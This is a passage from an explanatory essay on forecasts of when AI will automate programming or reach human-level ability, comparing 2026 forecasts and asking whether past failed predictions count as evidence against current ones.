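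The project's dates moved later, then earlier. 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the project's December 2025 model put the automated coder in May 2031, about four years later than its previous model. Kokotajlo's own median was then late 2029. It moved to mid-2028 in April 2026 and to November 2027 in August, so it became about two years earlier in eight months. The table compares the August forecasts with others published in 2026.

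| Forecast | What it is about | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | January 2029 |
| Lifland, August | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| *State of AI Report*, October | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Survey of December 2024, published in September | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, June | AI better than top experts at most non-physical work | 2050 |

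The first three forecasts are medians, and the ranges around them differ more than the medians do. Kokotajlo gives a 90 per cent chance by April 2030, while Lifland does not reach 90 per cent until October 2070. All three assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a deliberate slowdown would not prove them wrong.

The panel's full definition, given in Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), requires the AI to surpass the top 10 per cent of experts in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That is much harder than automating programming, which explains some of the 20-year gap between the panel's date and the AI Futures Project's. The difference in definitions can't explain why the panel's date is also later than the survey's, because the survey's definition is stricter. It covers every task, including physical ones, and requires machines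 to be cheaper than people. The panel and the survey's respondents must either disagree or have interpreted their questions differently.

### Does a record of failure predict more failure?

Every forecast of full human-level AI by a date before 2026 has failed, unless one accepts a generous definition. This supports part of the common argument that experts have promised human-level AI for seventy years, have been wrong every time, and are therefore wrong now as well.

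But this would also be true if such a machine were about to arrive. Suppose that a technology will appear in 2030, and that every year from 1960 onwards somebody predicts it will arrive within 20 years. By the end of 2029, 50 forecasts have come due and all 50 have failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened before, would give the next forecast a 1 in 52 chance of being correct. Yet that forecast is correct, and so are all the later ones. The 50 earlier forecasts all failed for the same reason, that the technology had not arrived yet, so their failures are not 50 separate pieces of evidence.

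The failures count against the forecasters. Anyone who said "within 20 years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000 evidently had no way to tell whether machine intelligence was closer in one of those years than in another. If a forecaster today relies on the same grounds, such as confidence after an early success, the record is a good reason to ignore the date. It is weaker evidence against a forecast that extends a measured trend, though it is still a reason to ask whether the trend leads to the goal. Computing power grew as Moravec predicted, but the resulting machines lacked the intelligence he expected.

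The recorded forecasts are also a biased sample. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and that exciting short-range forecasts are more likely to be published. It estimates that these effects together could make the recorded dates a few decades too early. Simon's forecast for 1980 is much better known than the more cautious survey of 1972. Forecasts that set dates far too late, like Hut's about Go, also failed, but they rarely appear on lists of failed AI predictions.

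Vague targets make any failure rate hard to calculate. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report* grades its own forecasts each year, and scored 2 of its previous 10 as correct, 5 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. But it cannot grade "AGI 2027" this way without first defining AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent of 103 AI researchers polled in October 2026 said that AGI already existed. Only 19.4 per cent said that current methods were enough to reach it, so at least a few seem to have believed that AGI existed but not that current methods could produce it.

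Armstrong and Sotala drew a more modest conclusion from past forecasts, that people should be much less certain about any date. That conclusion holds up, although their comparison of experts does not, and it applies to late dates as well as early ones. Anyone who had learned from Simon and Minsky only that AI forecasts come true late would have bet heavily against a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Nor would AI succeeding earlier than forecast in mathematics have been a good reason to expect a million robotaxis in 2020.
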